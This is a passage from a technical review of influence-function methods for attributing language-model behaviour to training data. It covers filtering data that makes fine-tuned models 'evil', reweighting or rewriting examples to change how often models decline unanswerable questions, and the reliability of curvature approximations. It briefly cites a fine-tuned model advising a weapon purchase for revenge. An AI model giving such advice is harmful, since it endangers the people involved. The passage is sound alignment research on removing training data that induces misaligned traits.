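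The query matters as much as the scoring method. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the loss on an answer with a measure of a trait inside the model. They took a direction v in the activations of one layer that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", and used as the query

f(θ) = vᵀa(x, θ)

where a(x, θ) is the layer's activation vector for the test text x. The rest of the influence calculation stayed the same, including the EK-FAC approximation.

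In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The most influential groups of training texts concerned legal terms, tax relief and food when the ordinary query was used, but oppression, conspiracy theories and crime when the trait was used as the query.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned. They filtered the data by score, retrained, and had another model rate the results. In their results section, they report that the trait query did better than the ordinary query on every dataset, but in the abstract they call the two comparable. On three of the four datasets, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.37 to 0.45. Misspecification alone cannot explain this difference, because both queries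 used the same models and curvature approximation.

A much simpler filter takes the dot product of v with the activations on each training text. It needs neither gradients nor curvature, and it scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds instead of about 1,160 seconds. On a real dataset of conversations, training on the 5% that this filter rated safest gave the same score for following instructions as training on the full dataset. The model's "evil" rating was 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 after training on the full dataset.

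The filter succeeded without estimating any causal effect, so success in a steering test may be weak evidence that an influence score is accurate. The gradient-based scores, which do estimate a causal effect, were more useful when the harm was not apparent in the text. On a dataset of mathematical mistakes, the filter sometimes failed completely to find the examples that made the model more "evil", while the gradient-based scores were more reliable.

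### Reweighting and rewriting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to make four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters more or less willing to decline questions that have no reliable answer. The query was the average log-probability of responses that declined to answer 300 such questions. They scored the fine-tuning data with EK-FAC, selected the highest- and lowest-scoring 2.5%, and retrained with those examples deleted or counted twice.

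According to the scores, deleting the lowest-scoring examples or doubling the highest-scoring ones should make a model decline more often. The effects were unstable and were sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted. The selected examples were neither reliably better nor reliably worse than random ones. Trying other weights did not reveal a consistent relationship between weight and effect.

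Luo and colleagues got different results when they kept the selected questions but rewrote the answers. The models declined more often when the new answers declined, and less often when the new answers attempted the question. Both changes had much larger effects than rewriting random examples.

The influence formula suggests why the two interventions can differ so much. Replacing example z with a rewritten version z′ removes one influence and adds another, so to first order the query changes by

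(I(z′) − I(z))/N

Suppose an example has a score of 3 and its rewritten version has a score of 20. Doubling the original changes the query by 3/N, while rewriting it changes the query by 17/N. The ranking uses only I(z), the original example's score, but the questions it selects may resemble the unanswerable test questions. If they do, new answers to them will also have a large influence. One of the selected examples asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland.

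The success of rewriting is therefore evidence that the ranking finds relevant questions, but not that the original scores were accurate. Luo and colleagues themselves say that rewriting does not test the formula's prediction.

Reweighting may have failed for several reasons. The query measures the probability of specific answers that decline, while the experiment tested whether the model declined in any wording. Fine-tuning may have stopped far from a minimum, and EK-FAC adds its own error. Misspecification could increase that error if the curvature was computed from actual labels.

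Dai and colleagues saw clear effects from removing 2.5% of the data, so the small share removed does not explain the failure either. Their models made about 15 passes over the corpus before evaluation, and their query was close to the accuracy they measured afterwards. Both differences could have made the effects of removal more predictable.

### Whether better curvature helps

On small image networks, more accurate curvature estimates generally gave more accurate influence scores, but the evidence for language models is weaker. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three influence methods on language models trained from scratch. The two that used curvature consistently outperformed plain gradient comparison, but EK-FAC's extra correction brought no clear improvement over K-FAC.

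The gain is smaller for fine-tuned adapters. Paulo and colleagues found EK-FAC only slightly better than comparing gradient directions, and used the gradient comparison, which is faster, for most of their later experiments. Li and colleagues got nearly identical results from LiSSA and plain gradients, which is consistent with a small gain, although damping may have caused the similarity.

Short training could explain why curvature matters so little here. For a short run of plain gradient descent, unrolling gives every direction nearly the same multiplier, roughly the sum of the learning rates. Paulo and colleagues trained for about 370 steps with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0001 and fell to zero, so the rates add up to about 0.02. A direction of curvature 1 would get a multiplier only about 1% smaller than a flat direction, and the plain comparison would be nearly exact. This estimate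 is only a rough guide because they used Adam, which takes larger steps where gradients are small. But if the estimate is roughly right, a perfect Hessian would barely improve the ranking, whether or not the model is correct.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods with one another on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Rankings from different families of methods had little correlation, and this held across models. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, so it does not show which family's rankings were accurate.

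Influence scores computed with and without the Hessian had negligible rank correlation over the training data, but Schoenegger and Roth could often use one score to predict which of two documents the other ranked higher. They interpret this as agreement about relative importance.

For each test example, their prediction test fits a single weight to the difference between two scores. That weight can be negative, so the test can succeed by reversing a ranking. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about +0.5 or −0.5, so if the average correlation is near zero, the two methods must rank documents similarly for some test examples and in nearly opposite orders for others. A developer deciding which data to delete could not treat such methods as interchangeable.

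### Training on text from a known model

None of these studies shows how much misspecification reduces accuracy, because none compares real text with text that the model family can represent exactly. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere. Li and colleagues used a language model, TinyLlama, to write the harmful answers in their training data, but that does not make Llama or Mistral correctly specified, since TinyLlama is a different network and the rest of the data came from another source.

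The set-up of Dai and colleagues would suit the experiment. A researcher could sample 2.4 million sentences from one of their trained models and train new models of the same design on them. The researcher would have to sample from the model's full probabilities. Berdoz and colleagues instead chose among the 50 most likely tokens and penalised repetition, and the model family may not contain the distribution of text produced that way.

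To study one grammatical phenomenon with five starting points, the researcher would need to train three models from each starting point: one on all the data, one without the high-scoring sentences and one without randomly chosen sentences. Dai and colleagues report a median of 23 hours per run, so these 15 runs would take about 345 hours on a single processor, compared with about 5,700 hours for their whole study.

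The drop in accuracy would not be a fair way to compare real and sampled text, because the evidence for a construction might be more concentrated in one corpus than in the other. It would be better to remove several groups from different parts of the ranking and measure how well each group's summed scores predict the change caused by removing it, although this requires more runs.

The researcher could also compute EK-FAC on each corpus twice, once with the actual next tokens and once with tokens drawn from the fitted model. If the version with drawn tokens predicts the results of retraining better than the other version, but only on real text, the likely cause is misspecification acting through the curvature matrix. If both versions do equally badly on both corpora, the cause is more likely unfinished training, damping or the choice of query.
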